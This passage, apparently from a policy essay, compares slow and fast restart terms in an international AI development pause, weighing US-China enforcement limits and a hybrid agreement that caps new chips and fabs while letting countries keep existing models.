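Under the slow agreement, the honest country cannot restart in time after the cheating, but it has 12 months to use sanctions or sabotage, compared with seven under the fast agreement. A slow restart is therefore better when other countries can force a defector to stop or can check that it has given up its head start, while a fast restart is better when the honest country can respond effectively only by resuming its own development.

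The United States and China would find it hard to force each other to stop, which favours terms that let both restart quickly. But both would then always be close to a race, and China would face a rival with about seven times as many chips.

Negotiators could also combine the two approaches according to what inspectors can check. They could limit new chips and chip factories, which are relatively easy to count, and let both countries keep their existing models and research teams, which are easy to hide. Neither country could then add much computing power without warning, and a country that complied could still restart quickly with the chips it already had.
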